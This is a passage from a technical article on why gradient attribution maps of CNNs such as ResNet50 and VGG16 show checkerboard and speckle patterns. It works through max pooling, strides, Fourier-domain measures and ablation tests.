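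Many windows also tie because a ReLU just before the pooling layer has set all their values to zero. These ties don't affect the image's gradient if the ReLU's derivative at zero is zero, as is usual, because the ReLU then blocks the gradient coming back from the pooling layer. But the grid is still visible in the gradient between the two layers.

Even a slight preference for one corner shows up clearly in the spectrum. If the top left corner wins 40% of the windows and the others 20% each, only 3% of the energy is in the grid peaks and 72% is in the noise. But in a 224×224 layer the noise is spread over about 50,000 frequencies and the grid energy over only three, so each peak has about 500 times the power of the noise around it. The grid may still be hard to see in the map itself. This calculation assumes a constant incoming gradient. A gradient that varies across the image spreads each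 peak over nearby frequencies.

### A varying incoming gradient

Average pooling gives a flat map only if the incoming gradient is flat. If the four incoming gradients in the 4×4 example are 4, 8, −4 and 12, average pooling fills the four windows with 1, 2, −1 and 3. The result is a map of 2×2 blocks with sharp edges, identical to the incoming gradient enlarged by nearest-neighbour interpolation and divided by four.

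The edges of the blocks contain high frequencies. When a horizontal wave with 12 cycles passes back through the layer, its spectral copy at 100 cycles is 17% as strong as the wave itself, about half the ratio for the filter (1, 1, 1)/3. The ratio rises with the wave's frequency and is 84% for a wave with 50 cycles, whose copy is at 62 cycles. Average pooling therefore removes the grid that comes from a constant gradient but only weakens the copies of a varying gradient.

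If the incoming gradients are independent and random with mean zero, average pooling produces noise whose power is proportional to cos²(u/2)·cos²(v/2), which falls to zero at the Nyquist frequency. Max pooling produces noise that is equally strong at all frequencies, whichever pixel in each window is the maximum. Real incoming gradients lie between constant and random, so the noise from max pooling may rise less steeply with frequency than the formula for a constant gradient predicts.

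### Overlapping windows and stride 1

ResNet50's max pooling layer uses 3×3 windows with a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows share a row or column, and a large value can be the maximum of several windows. In the row 1, 2, 9, 3, 1, for example, the 9 is the maximum of both three-value windows, so it receives a gradient of 2 if each window passes back a gradient of 1.

Average pooling with these windows is the equal-weight 3×3 filter from the discussion of strided convolutions, so it produces the same grid. Replacing a 3×3 max pooling layer with average pooling of the same window and stride therefore removes the speckle but not the grid.

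Max pooling leaves the same grid on average, since each of the nine positions in a window is equally likely to hold the maximum if the values are random. The speckle appears on top of this grid, and overlap between windows makes it stronger because a position that holds the maximum in one window is more likely to hold it in the next.

With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edges belongs to the same number of windows, so average pooling gives a flat map for a constant gradient and blurs a varying one. Max pooling also produces no grid, but it still produces speckle. For example, with windows of two, the row 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 0 gets the gradient 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0.

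For a constant incoming gradient and independent random values in the feature map, the energy divides as follows.

| Pooling layer | Frequency zero | Grid peaks | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2×2, stride 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average, 3×3, stride 2 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Max, 2×2, stride 2 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Max, 3×3, stride 2 | 12% | 3% | 85% |
| Max, 2×2, stride 1 | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| Max, 1×1, stride 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% |

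### "Max pooling" with a single candidate

The max pooling layer in the last row of the table has a 1×1 window, which contains only one value, so taking the maximum changes nothing. With a stride of 2, such a layer only subsamples its input, so the same corner of every 2×2 group gets the whole gradient, whatever the photograph shows.

This case matters because of ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet50. *Gradient strikes back* (Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Saliency Strikes Back*, reports checkerboard patterns in the network's gradients and attributes them to max pooling between its blocks. In the implementation published by the deep-learning library Keras, three blocks halve the resolution, from 56 to 28, 28 to 14 and 14 to 7. The shortcut in each is a max pooling layer with a 1×1 window and a stride of 2. Muzellec and colleagues probably used this implementation,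 because they use Keras's layer names.

A gradient that travels from the 7×7 layer back to the 56×56 layer through shortcuts alone reaches only 49 of the 3,136 positions, one in 64, because no shortcut mixes neighbouring positions. The main path of each of the three blocks contains a 3×3 convolution with stride 2, which carries the gradient to the other positions too but leaves its own grid.

Averaging gradient maps over many images helps distinguish subsampling from true max pooling. If the position of the maximum varies randomly between images, the average approaches the map that average pooling would give. Subsampling always selects the same corner of each window, so the same grid appears in every map and remains in the average. Muzellec and colleagues still saw a checkerboard after averaging the gradients of 128 images, as expected from the 1×1 shortcuts and strided convolutions in ResNet50V2.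 SmoothGrad also averages maps, so it can weaken the speckle that true max pooling produces when the largest values in a window are close, but not the grid from 1×1 pooling.

The label "max pooling" can also mislead someone who swaps layers to find the cause of the artefacts. With a 1×1 window and the same stride, max pooling and average pooling give exactly the same gradient, because the maximum and the average of one number are both that number. The weaker checkerboard that Muzellec and colleagues saw with average pooling must therefore come from using larger windows or from replacing the strided convolutions, which they also did.

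A checkerboard also appears in VGG16, whose 2×2 pooling windows would leave no grid if the maximum fell at a random position in each window. Ties at zero could explain the pattern if the gradient was inspected between a pooling layer and the ReLU before it. Smooth slopes in the feature maps could also explain it.

The only max pooling layer in ResNet50V2 that takes the maximum of more than one value is the 3×3 layer near the image. Its input is padded with a border of zeros, and no ReLU comes before it, so the other values can be negative. If all the other values in a window along the top or left edge are negative, the maximum is a zero from the border, and that window's gradient reaches no pixel.

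For the original ResNet50, the same Keras file uses a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 on both branches of the blocks that halve the resolution, so three in four input positions get no gradient. Implementations that put the stride on the 3×3 convolution do not have these gaps, so one has to check a ResNet50's code before predicting the pattern.

### The early link to high-frequency artefacts

Researchers connected max pooling with high-frequency artefacts before they studied it in attribution maps. In *Geodesics of learned representations*, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) computed a sequence of images between a photograph and a copy that was shifted by 8 pixels, rotated by 4° or enlarged by 10%. They chose the sequence so that the output of VGG16's third pooling layer changed as directly as possible. The images in between looked like double exposures, with conspicuous aliasing artefacts. If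 the network had represented the transformation smoothly, they would have shown the photograph gradually shifting, rotating or growing.

Hénaff and Simoncelli inferred that max pooling caused the artefacts, since VGG16's convolutions don't subsample. They replaced it with L2 pooling, the square root of a weighted average of the squared values, using smoothly tapering 6×6 windows. Most of the artefacts disappeared and the sequences came close to the true movements. The replacement changed both the operation and the window's size and shape, so the experiment does not separate the effect of taking the maximum from that of subsampling without enough blur. They themselves attributed the artefacts to the lack of blur. They examined synthesised images and did not measure attribution maps.

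L2 pooling routes the gradient more evenly than max pooling, giving each pixel a share proportional to its weight times its value. With equal weights, the values 1, 3, 4 and 0 from the 4×4 example would get gradients of 0.10, 0.29, 0.39 and 0, where max pooling gives 0, 0, 1 and 0. The tapering window also gives even and odd positions the same total weight, as any symmetric window of even width does at stride 2. A flat feature map with a constant incoming gradient therefore produces no grid.

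A year later, in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena and colleagues cited this result to support their suspicion about max pooling. They had seen irregular artefacts as well as checkerboards in images from DeepDream, a program that adjusts an image step by step to excite parts of a network. They did not test the suspicion, but varying winners would produce such irregular speckle.

*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) qualifies the earlier claim that max pooling causes aliasing. It shows that a network's first max pooling layer can sometimes reduce aliasing in the forward pass, because its output then resembles a quantity that hardly changes when the image shifts. The gradient can still be speckled. In a strided convolution, the same number determines both the aliasing and the grid, but this depends on the layer being linear, and max pooling is not. For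 example, max pooling over a window of two pixels turns both 0, 5 and 5, 0 into 5, so a shift of one pixel leaves the output unchanged but moves the whole gradient to the neighbouring pixel.

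## Measuring the pattern in the frequency domain

Strided layers put energy at a few fixed frequencies, while max pooling adds noise that is stronger at higher frequencies. A Fourier transform of an attribution map can show which of these it contains, as long as earlier processing has not moved or erased the pattern.

### Preparing the map

It is safest to start with the signed input gradient, at the network's input size and before any processing for display. Taking absolute values changes the frequencies in a map because it turns troughs into crests. A wave of 28 cycles becomes a constant plus a wave of 56 cycles and weaker waves at multiples of 56. On a 224-pixel image, 28 and 56 cycles are the grid frequencies of cumulative strides of 8 and 4, so someone who takes absolute values first may attribute the pattern to the wrong layer.

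Gradient times input is also a poor starting point, because multiplying by the photograph spreads each peak over nearby frequencies and adds the photograph's own detail. A heat map saved as a JPEG is worse, because JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels, which can leave a faint grid at exactly 28 cycles.

The three colour channels need separate transforms, because their gradients can cancel when summed. If the gradient is +1, −1, +1, −1 in the red channel and −1, +1, −1, +1 in the blue one, the sum is zero everywhere, even though the model is sensitive to an alternating pattern in either colour. Filters that compare one colour with another can produce such opposite gradients. After the transforms, the squared magnitudes of the three spectra can be added without cancellation, since they are never negative.

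For a map g of N×N pixels, the transform is

G[k, l] = (1/N²) · Σₘ Σₙ g[m, n] · e^(−2πi(km + ln)/N)

where k and l are the vertical and horizontal frequencies in cycles per image. The squared magnitude of G[k, l] is the energy at that frequency. Software numbers the frequencies from 0 to N − 1, but those above N/2 stand for negative ones. In a 224-pixel map, entry 212 is the frequency −12, a wave of 12 cycles. Most plots shift the spectrum so that frequency zero is in the centre and the Nyquist frequency is at the border.

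### Where the peaks must fall

In an N × N pixel image, a pattern that repeats every p pixels in both directions can have energy only where both frequencies are multiples of N/p. For cumulative strides of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the lowest nonzero multiples are 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cycles in a 224-pixel image, as given earlier, and 192, 96, 48, 24 and 12 cycles in a 384-pixel image.

In the two-dimensional spectrum, a stride of p produces a regular lattice of p² − 1 points besides frequency zero. A stride of 2 produces three, at (112, 0), (0, 112) and (112, 112), and a stride of 4 produces fifteen, including those three. A cumulative stride of 32 produces 1,023 points only 7 cycles apart, and the lowest lie among the frequencies of the objects in the photograph. Fine grids are therefore much easier to recognise than coarse ones.

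Sharp points appear only if the gradient entering the strided layer has a constant part. A signed gradient often averages close to zero, in which case most of the energy lies around the points instead of on them. For example, the earlier 12-cycle wave produces a copy at 100 cycles and nothing at 112. It is therefore better to compare a small neighbourhood of each predicted point with the rest of the spectrum, first by eye and before any averaging.

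### A grid that absolute values erase

The blank-image gradient of Herdt and colleagues, which repeats the filter with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), shows what a pure grid looks like after the transform. With rows m and columns n counted from zero, it equals

½ · [1 + (−1)ᵐ + (−1)ⁿ − (−1)ᵐ⁺ⁿ]

which is −1 where both numbers are odd and +1 everywhere else.

Every squared value is 1, so the total energy is 1. Each of the four terms has a strength of ½ and therefore an energy of ¼. One quarter of the energy is at frequency zero, and the other three quarters are in the alternating rows, the alternating columns and the checkerboard. These three patterns are all at the Nyquist frequency, which is 8 cycles across the 16-pixel image that Herdt and colleagues used.

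Taking absolute values, as is usual for display, makes the map flat and moves all its energy to frequency zero, so a transform of the displayed map would show no grid.

A grid can also show up in the spectrum of the absolute values but not in that of the signed map. If a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 passes back values of +1 or −1 at random, the signed map has on average the same energy at every frequency, even though three in four of its pixels are exactly zero and form a perfect grid. It is therefore worth transforming both maps, starting with the signed one.

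### Averaging over images

A single map may have strong waves by chance, so the next step is to repeat the measurement on many images. One way is to average the magnitudes of the spectra, as Muzellec and colleagues did. This keeps both speckle and grids, because magnitudes cannot cancel.

The alternative is to average the signed maps first, as in the earlier check for 1×1 pooling, and then transform the result. Averaging over 1,000 images shrinks independent speckle by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) but preserves the full strength of a grid that has the same sign in every image. If the grid's sign depends on the photograph or the class, the grid partly cancels too, so a weak peak in the spectrum of the averaged map does not rule out a grid in the individual maps.

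### Summary measures and their blind spots

**The Fourier signature** is the average strength of a map at each spatial frequency, over all directions. Muzellec and colleagues compute it by averaging the magnitudes on each circle around the centre of the spectrum. This suits speckle, which has no preferred direction, but makes a grid hard to distinguish from general high-frequency power. On a 224-pixel map, the circle of radius 112 contains more than 600 frequencies, and only two of them are grid peaks for stride 2. In the earlier example of a max pooling layer whose top left corner wins 40% of the windows, each grid peak has about 22 times the magnitude of the surrounding noise, but the two peaks raise the average on their circle by less than 10%.

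The checkerboard peak at (112, 112) is easier to see. It lies 158 cycles from the centre, in the corner of the spectrum, where a ring one cycle wide contains only five frequencies. It appears as an upturn at the end of the curve, unless the curve stops at 112.

**The slope** is that of the straight line that best fits the signature. It is usually negative, since most maps are weaker at high frequencies. Under Muzellec and colleagues' definition, a steeply negative slope means little high-frequency power and a slope near zero means a lot, but they use "lower" inconsistently. They describe white-box maps, which have more high-frequency power, as having a lower slope than black-box maps, but they also call the slope lower after average pooling, which reduces that power. "Steep" and "flat" are less ambiguous. On a linear scale, doubling every value in the map doubles the slope, so maps need a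 common scale before their slopes can be compared. A straight line also cannot represent a narrow peak in the middle of the curve, such as a grid at 56 cycles.

**Expected frequency** comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, who use it to measure how complex a gradient map is:

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

Here ω is the spatial frequency and S(ω) is the power at that frequency, averaged over directions. The formula gives an average frequency only if the total of S is 1, which it does not state. Without this condition, doubling the gradient quadruples the result. The result also depends on whether the power on each circle is averaged or summed. For white noise with frequencies up to 112 cycles, averaging gives an expected frequency of 56 and summing gives 75, because larger circles contain more frequencies.

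A single number cannot distinguish a few sharp peaks from a broad rise, and the curves of Mehrpanah and colleagues contain both. They compared networks whose ReLUs they had smoothed to different degrees, and found spikes at middle frequencies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Some curves also jumped at the highest frequencies, which they suggest comes from the model's reliance on the edges of objects. Downsampling layers could also cause the jump, since the spectrum of an edge normally falls steadily instead of rising at the end. Their two versions of Imagenette, about 112 and 224 pixels wide, could help separate the effects of architecture and image content. A spike caused by a stride would stay at the same number of cycles per pixel in both versions, whereas one caused by the objects should stay at roughly the same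 number of cycles per image.

**Total variation**, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, needs no transform. Herdt and colleagues first subtract each channel's mean and divide by its average absolute value, so that the result does not depend on the size of the gradient, and then average over the channels. The measure works for comparing two versions of a map, but it gives no information about direction or period. Stripes that alternate between +1 and −1 have the same total variation as pixels that are +1 or −1 at random. Coarse grids add little to the total, and a wave with a period of 32 pixels scores about a tenth as much as the stripes.

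**Mean gradient size per phase** is the most direct check for a stride. It is calculated by grouping the pixels by phase and averaging the absolute values in each group. For a 3×3 filter with stride 2 and random weights, this tests the prediction from the weight counts that the brightest phase would be about twice as bright as the dimmest. The signed averages are also useful because they contain exactly the same information as the lattice points in the spectrum.

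These averages are all equal for irregular speckle, and also for patches of grid whose phase changes between regions, as can happen with max pooling on smooth shading. The method also works only with the right period. Repeating it with a period of 7 provides a control, because 7 divides 224 but no stride in ResNet50 produces that period. Any differences between the phases then show how much variation to expect by chance.

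**A grid score** compares directions. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling*, study a model that draws a scene from new viewpoints, and they wanted to quantify grids in its internal features. Their Grid Artifact Score is

GAS = 10 · log₁₀(E_axis / E_diag)

where E_axis is the energy at middle and high frequencies near the horizontal and vertical axes of the spectrum, and E_diag is the energy in matching sectors along the diagonals. A score of 13.1 decibels, which they measured in one layer of the original model, means about 20 times as much energy near the axes.

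Wu and colleagues tested the score on 128 synthetic backgrounds. It rose steadily as they added a stronger grid, while white noise changed it by less than 0.12 decibels and low-frequency structure by less than 0.01. This is an advantage over the Fourier signature, but the score works better for some stride grids than others. A checkerboard lowers the score because its peak is on the diagonal. When a stride of 4 produces fifteen equally strong peaks, the score stays near zero because six lie on the axes and five on the diagonals. Buildings, shelves and horizons can also raise the score, because straight horizontal and vertical edges put energy on the axes.

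The following table lists the measures for five artificial 224-pixel maps. Expected frequency here is the energy-weighted average over all individual frequencies after removing the mean, and total variation is the average per pair of neighbours after applying Herdt and colleagues' scaling. The last two columns give the largest phase average minus the smallest, for a period of 2.

| Map | Expected frequency | Total variation | Energy on axes and diagonals | Phase gap, signed | Phase gap, absolute |
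|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating columns, ±1 | 112 | 1 | All on axes | 2 | 0 |
| Checkerboard, ±1 | 158 | 2 | All on diagonals | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated filter (1, 1), (1, −1) | 127 | 1.3 | 2 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Random ±1 at every pixel | 86 | 1 | Equal | about 0 | 0 |
| Random ±1 at one pixel in four, otherwise 0 | 86 | 2 | Equal | about 0 | 1 |

Only the two phase columns together separate all the grids from the plain speckle in the fourth row. This works because the period is known in advance. When the period is unknown, it is better to start with the two-dimensional spectrum.

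### White-box, gray-box and black-box maps

Muzellec and colleagues used the Fourier signature to compare families of attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The white-box group included raw gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and the black-box group included RISE and occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time. They placed Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ in a gray-box group because both use the gradient only in the last layers.

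On ResNet50V2, the white-box maps had the most high-frequency power, the black-box maps the least, and the gray-box maps were in between. In the two-dimensional spectra, the white-box maps likewise have noticeable energy almost everywhere, while the energy of the other maps is concentrated near the centre. (The caption under these plots swaps the two descriptions.) Each plot is normalised separately, so readers can compare the shapes of the spectra but not the overall strength of the maps. Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and for a vision transformer.

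The families differ clearly, but much of the difference comes from the coarse grids used to produce the smoother maps. For example, if RISE enlarges its 7×7 masks linearly, the enlargement reduces every wave above 7 cycles per image to less than 5% of its strength, whether or not the model depends on those waves.

The comparison also can't be used to identify the source of the extra power in white-box maps. Strides, max pooling, fluctuating derivatives and real fine detail would all flatten the signature. The vision transformer has no pooling layers between its blocks, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation there. Some white-box methods also square the gradients, which changes their frequency content much as taking absolute values does.

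### Differences in size

Muzellec and colleagues follow the slope from layer to layer, but warn against comparing it between network blocks that work at different resolutions. Suppose the signature falls in a straight line from 1 at frequency zero to 0.2 at the Nyquist frequency. A 56-pixel map reaches the Nyquist frequency at 28 cycles across its width, so the slope is −0.029. A 112-pixel map reaches it at 56 cycles, so the slope is −0.014. The larger map seems to have more high-frequency power, although the two curves have the same shape. Measuring frequency in cycles per pixel removes this difference if both spectra are normalised in the same way.

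Resizing the attribution map itself is riskier. Halving it by averaging 2×2 blocks removes the finest grid, while keeping every second pixel turns that grid into a constant or a coarser pattern. Enlarging the map leaves the grid at 112 cycles per image, which is no longer the Nyquist frequency, and the interpolation may weaken the grid or add copies of it at other frequencies.

### Borders

The discrete Fourier transform treats a map as if it repeated in both directions, so a difference between the left and right borders counts as a sharp edge. For example, a row that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over 224 pixels has no fine detail, but the jump back to 0 puts energy at every frequency. The wave at 112 cycles is 1.4% as strong as the wave at 1 cycle. In two dimensions, these jumps create a bright cross along the axes, which can also raise the Grid Artifact Score.

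The usual remedy is to subtract the mean and multiply the map by a window that fades to zero at the borders. This widens each grid peak slightly but hardly moves it. Cropping also helps, because padding changes the gradient near the borders. Removing 32 pixels from every side leaves a 160×160 map, whose side length is divisible by all of ResNet50's cumulative strides, so the grids lie at 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 cycles per crop.

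If the map's width is not a multiple of the pattern's period, the peak in the spectrum falls between two sampled frequencies and spreads. For example, the finest stripes repeat every two pixels, so they have a frequency of 112.5 cycles across a 225-pixel map. Cropping one row and one column solves this.

### What a cut-off of 15 means

Muzellec and colleagues give σ, the cut-off of their low-pass filter, in cycles per image, with values from 224 downward. Taken literally, the highest values are impossible, because a wave on a 224-pixel grid can have at most 112 cycles horizontally or vertically and 158 diagonally.

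σ has two plausible readings. DEEL's *FORGrad*, the documentation of the filter in the software library Xplique, calls σ a bandwidth and states that a value equal to the image width keeps everything. This suggests that σ is the full width of the region kept in the centred spectrum, from negative to positive frequencies. The default of 15 for 224-pixel images would then keep waves of up to 7 cycles. But in a proof in the 2023 version of their paper, Muzellec and colleagues count 4σ² frequencies in the region kept, a square of side 2σ. By that count, σ is the highest frequency kept, so 15 keeps waves of up to 15 cycles and any value from 112 to 224 removes nothing.

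In a ResNet50 map, the default filter keeps the 7-cycle grid from a cumulative stride of 32 whether σ is the full width or the highest frequency kept. It keeps the 14-cycle grid from a stride of 16 only under the second reading. A user of the library can find out which reading applies by setting σ to 15 and filtering a map that consists of a single 10-cycle wave. The wave disappears only if σ is the full width.

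## Finding which operation causes the pattern

A spectrum can show that a ResNet50 map has energy at 56 cycles, but that energy could come from the max pooling layer, a strided convolution deeper in the network, or the photograph. Changing one thing at a time and measuring the map again can identify the cause.

| What to change | What points to the layers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The layer where one records the gradient | The pattern appears between a layer's output and its input | Resolution changes along the way, and the pattern may fade before it reaches the pixels |
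| The weights, from trained to random | The pattern remains | Effects of ReLU remain too |
| The image, to a blank or random one | The pattern remains | Blank images create ties in max pooling |
| The image's position, by one pixel | The pattern stays where it was | Speckle neither stays nor follows the image |
| One type of layer | The pattern weakens | The new layer may differ in more than one way |
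| The stride | The period changes with it | Later layers receive maps of a different size |

### Recording the gradient layer by layer

Software can save the gradient at the input and output of any layer during a single backward pass. If the gradient is smooth at a downsampling layer's output but has a grid at its input, that layer caused the grid. The grid's period, measured in input positions, equals the layer's stride, so comparing the mean gradient magnitude per phase works as well on a 14×14 map as on a 224×224 one. In a residual network, the gradients from the main path and the shortcut need to be recorded separately because they add together at the start of the block.

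Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient through ResNet50V2 in this way, using the slope of the Fourier signature. They saw no strong high-frequency pattern in the block nearest the output, which backpropagation reaches first. A checkerboard appeared after the first downsampling step, and high-frequency power grew as the gradient moved toward the image. The slope jumped toward zero at each step between blocks and stayed fairly stable inside them. VGG16 showed the same jumps at its pooling layers, but its convolutions then smoothed the gradient again within each block.

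The jumps are weaker evidence than they seem, because each occurs where the resolution doubles, and doubling the resolution can change the slope by itself. In the earlier example, the signature of a 56-pixel map falls from 1 to 0.2, with a slope of −0.029. A perfect enlargement to 112 pixels would add nothing above the old frequency limit, but the slope would still move to −0.020. Comparisons within a block, or between two networks at the same layer, avoid this problem because the maps are the same size.

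A grid in a hidden layer may also fade before it reaches the pixels. Herdt and colleagues made attribution maps for ResNet34 with DeepLift, a method that compares each activation with its value for a baseline image. The maps for hidden layers showed a strong checkerboard, while those for the input looked smooth. Anyone who finds a grid in a hidden layer therefore has to check whether it reaches the pixels, where its period would equal the cumulative stride.

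### Random weights

An untrained network has the same layers as a trained one but has learned nothing about images. Muzellec and colleagues found that the slope changed similarly in trained and untrained versions of ResNet50V2. In VGG16, the untrained version had slightly more high-frequency power, so training had slightly reduced the effect rather than caused it.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reports the same kind of result for networks that generate images. A generator's transposed convolutions perform the same operation as the backward pass of a strided convolution. Odena and colleagues found patterns with periods of 2 and 4 pixels in the generated images when the last two layers used transposed convolutions, and only the 2-pixel period when just the last layer did. These generators produced artefacts even before training. When every layer instead enlarged its input by nearest-neighbour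 interpolation and then applied an ordinary convolution, there were no artefacts before or after training. These experiments match each period to a layer, which a comparison of overall high-frequency power cannot do.

A pattern that appears even with random weights does not require learned features, but it could still come from the ReLUs, pooling layers or strides, which an untrained network also contains. Two networks can also have the same spectral slope but different grids, because the weights determine which phase is brightest. For this reason, it helps to compare the phase averages of the trained and untrained networks as well as their spectra.

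### Blank images, random images and shifted images

Alsallakh and colleagues looked for artefacts in the forward pass by feeding networks blank or random images. Blank images make most feature maps constant, so lines and grids stand out. One network, DeepLab-V3, labels each pixel of a street scene. For a blank grey image, most maps in one of its late layers were constant, but several contained lines that also appeared with real photographs.

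Blank and random images are also useful for studying gradients. A blank image has no detail to show up in the gradient map, so any grid must come from the network. But a blank image creates a tie in every max pooling window away from the borders, which produces a perfect grid that a photograph would not. Random images avoid these ties, and averaging the gradients over many of them suppresses the speckle.

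Dilated convolutions can also produce regular patterns. When Alsallakh and colleagues added a small stimulus to a blank image, a layer of DeepLab-V3 responded at nine evenly spaced places. The spacing matched the layer's dilation, which is the distance between the positions that the filter uses. In the backward pass, a dilated 3×3 filter likewise spreads each incoming gradient over nine separate positions. These nine positions move with the stimulus, whereas a stride grid stays fixed.

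The shift test uses this difference. It compares the gradient maps of two equally sized crops, taken one pixel apart horizontally from a larger photograph. Cropping avoids a blank strip at the edge, and the equal size keeps the padding the same. After trimming the maps' borders and removing the low frequencies, one correlates the second map with the first twice, once with the first map in its original position and once with it shifted by one pixel to match the shift in the photograph.

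If the maps contain only a grid of alternating columns, the correlation is 1 in the original position and −1 after the move. If they contain only fine detail that follows the photograph, and neighbouring pixels are unrelated, the correlation is close to 0 in the original position and 1 after the move. Real maps are mixtures. If 40% of the energy belongs to the grid, 30% follows the photograph and 30% does neither, the correlations are 0.4 and −0.1. Their sum, 0.3, is the share that follows the photograph.

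A horizontal shift cannot reveal a grid of alternating rows, because the grid looks the same after the shift. A diagonal shift has the same problem with a checkerboard. Running the test once horizontally and once vertically avoids both problems. For longer periods, the shift should be half a period, such as 4 pixels for a cumulative stride of 8. That shift also distinguishes the stride's grid from the 8-pixel blocks in a JPEG photograph, because those blocks move with the photograph.

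When the photograph is shifted slightly, speckle from max pooling usually neither stays in place nor moves with the photograph, because even a small shift changes which value is largest in many windows. A shift of 32 pixels, the cumulative stride of ResNet50, serves as a control. Every layer then samples the photograph at the same points as before, so nearly the whole map should move with the photograph, apart from the effects of the borders and of content that has entered or left the crop.

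Odena and colleagues saw a related effect in DeepDream. When the program applied the network to the same position at every step, the images had severe artefacts. Changing the position between steps reduced the artefacts, as expected if the grid pattern in the gradient is fixed to the network's sampling positions.

### Swapping a layer

The most direct way to test whether a type of layer causes the pattern is to replace it, but the new layer should differ from the old one in only one respect. Herdt and colleagues came close to this with strided convolutions. They replaced each one except the first with an ordinary 3×3 convolution, a bilinear reduction to half size and a second 3×3 convolution. They trained only these new parts, to match the output of the layer they replaced. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 76.15% to 76.05%.

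The total variation of the gradient in hidden layers fell by 8% in ResNet50, 11% in ResNet34, 14% in a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes to the image, and 17% in a ResNet18 that detects tumours. Strided convolutions therefore cause some of the roughness in these networks, but most of it remains after their removal. The first strided convolution stayed in place, so the experiment provides no evidence about the grid with a period of 2 pixels in the input gradient. The extra convolutions may also have smoothed the gradient themselves.

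The close match in accuracy does not show that the smoother gradient is correct for the original network. Two networks can give nearly the same outputs on all ordinary photographs and still differ in their sensitivity to a faint one-pixel checkerboard, because photographs rarely contain one. Training the new layer to imitate the old one on photographs therefore does little to make it match that sensitivity.

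Herdt and colleagues also averaged each strided layer's gradient over four positions one pixel apart, without changing the network. This lowered the total variation by 13% in ResNet50, more than the replacement did. But the averaging is a 2×2 blur, which reduces fine roughness from any source, so the larger drop does not mean that strides cause more of the roughness.

A repair can work without fixing the problem that motivated it. Shu gives zero insertion in the backward pass as one reason for rescaling the gradient between stages of a network. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, rescaling raises the backward signal's structural similarity to the photograph from 4.8 to 41.7, where 100 is a perfect match. But the correction only subtracts each channel's mean, multiplies the channel by a single number and adds a constant. It can change how channels combine and how much grid the next layer adds, but it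 cannot remove a grid already present in a channel.

*Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) reports the opposite swap in networks that both classify images and reconstruct them from hidden layers. In a small VGG-style network for 32×32 images, replacing max pooling with strided convolutions removed the checkerboards from the reconstructions. This counts against the idea that strided convolutions always produce a visible checkerboard. However, the experiment also lengthened the inference process during training, and it examined reconstructed images, not attribution maps.

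Odena and colleagues tested the first layer separately, using pairs of networks in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's gradient trains the generator, so a grid in that gradient can appear in the images. When the generator was biased neither for nor against checkerboards, a stride-2 convolution in the discriminator's first layer led to strong artefacts with a period of 2 pixels, while an ordinary first convolution led to very mild ones. This evidence is indirect because they examined the images, not the gradient, but it concerns the layer that Herdt and colleagues left in place.

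### Changing the stride of max pooling

Muzellec and colleagues changed the stride of the max pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1 produced less high-frequency power than a stride of 2, while strides of 2 and 4 gave similar results. VGG16's fully connected layers take a 7×7 map, and changing the stride changes the map's size, so the networks compared differ in more than their strides.

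Strides 2 and 4 give similar results, but the stride may still matter. If the windows stay at 2×2 and the largest value falls at a random position in each, a constant incoming gradient produces noise with the same spectrum at both strides, apart from a constant factor. At stride 4, however, the windows cover only a quarter of the pixels, which adds grid peaks.

| Stride of 2×2 max pooling | Frequency zero | Grid peaks | Noise |
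|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 19% | 75% |

The peaks occupy only eight points in the two-dimensional spectrum, and the Fourier signature averages them with hundreds of other frequencies. Phase averages with a period of 4 would show the difference clearly. A change in period is also better evidence than a change in total power, because a different stride must change the grid's period, while many other changes to a network can alter its high-frequency power.

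### Is max pooling the main source?

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max pooling appears to be a primary source of the high frequencies, although they also name striding in their introduction. Later papers report this finding differently. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) attributes the artefacts mainly to max pooling and striding, while *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* mentions only pooling.

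There is good evidence that max pooling causes the pattern in VGG16. The network downsamples only in its pooling layers, so replacing max pooling with average pooling does not change the convolutions' strides. With max pooling, the signature rose toward high frequencies after each pooling layer, whereas with average pooling, high-frequency power fell below its level after the convolutions and the checkerboard disappeared. If the pooling windows kept their size and stride, the difference must come from taking the average instead of the maximum, or from the effects of that change on the rest of the network.

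In ResNet50V2, however, average pooling replaced the strided convolutions as well as the max pooling layers, and the 1×1 max pooling layers between blocks in the Keras version only subsample. The experiment therefore shows that smoother downsampling gives a smoother gradient, but not that taking a maximum caused the pattern.

The averaged network also keeps some high-frequency power. Its signature turns upward at the top frequencies, which Muzellec and colleagues suggest may come from striding. Striding could be the cause even if no strided convolution remained, because the average pooling layers have a stride too. Suppose, in one dimension, that the incoming gradient's waves have strengths inversely proportional to their frequencies. After the gradient passes back through average pooling with windows of two, the strength decreases with frequency until half the Nyquist frequency, then rises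 by 11% toward the top, where the copies of the strongest waves lie. Windows of three would leave a larger peak, since they produce a grid even from a constant gradient.

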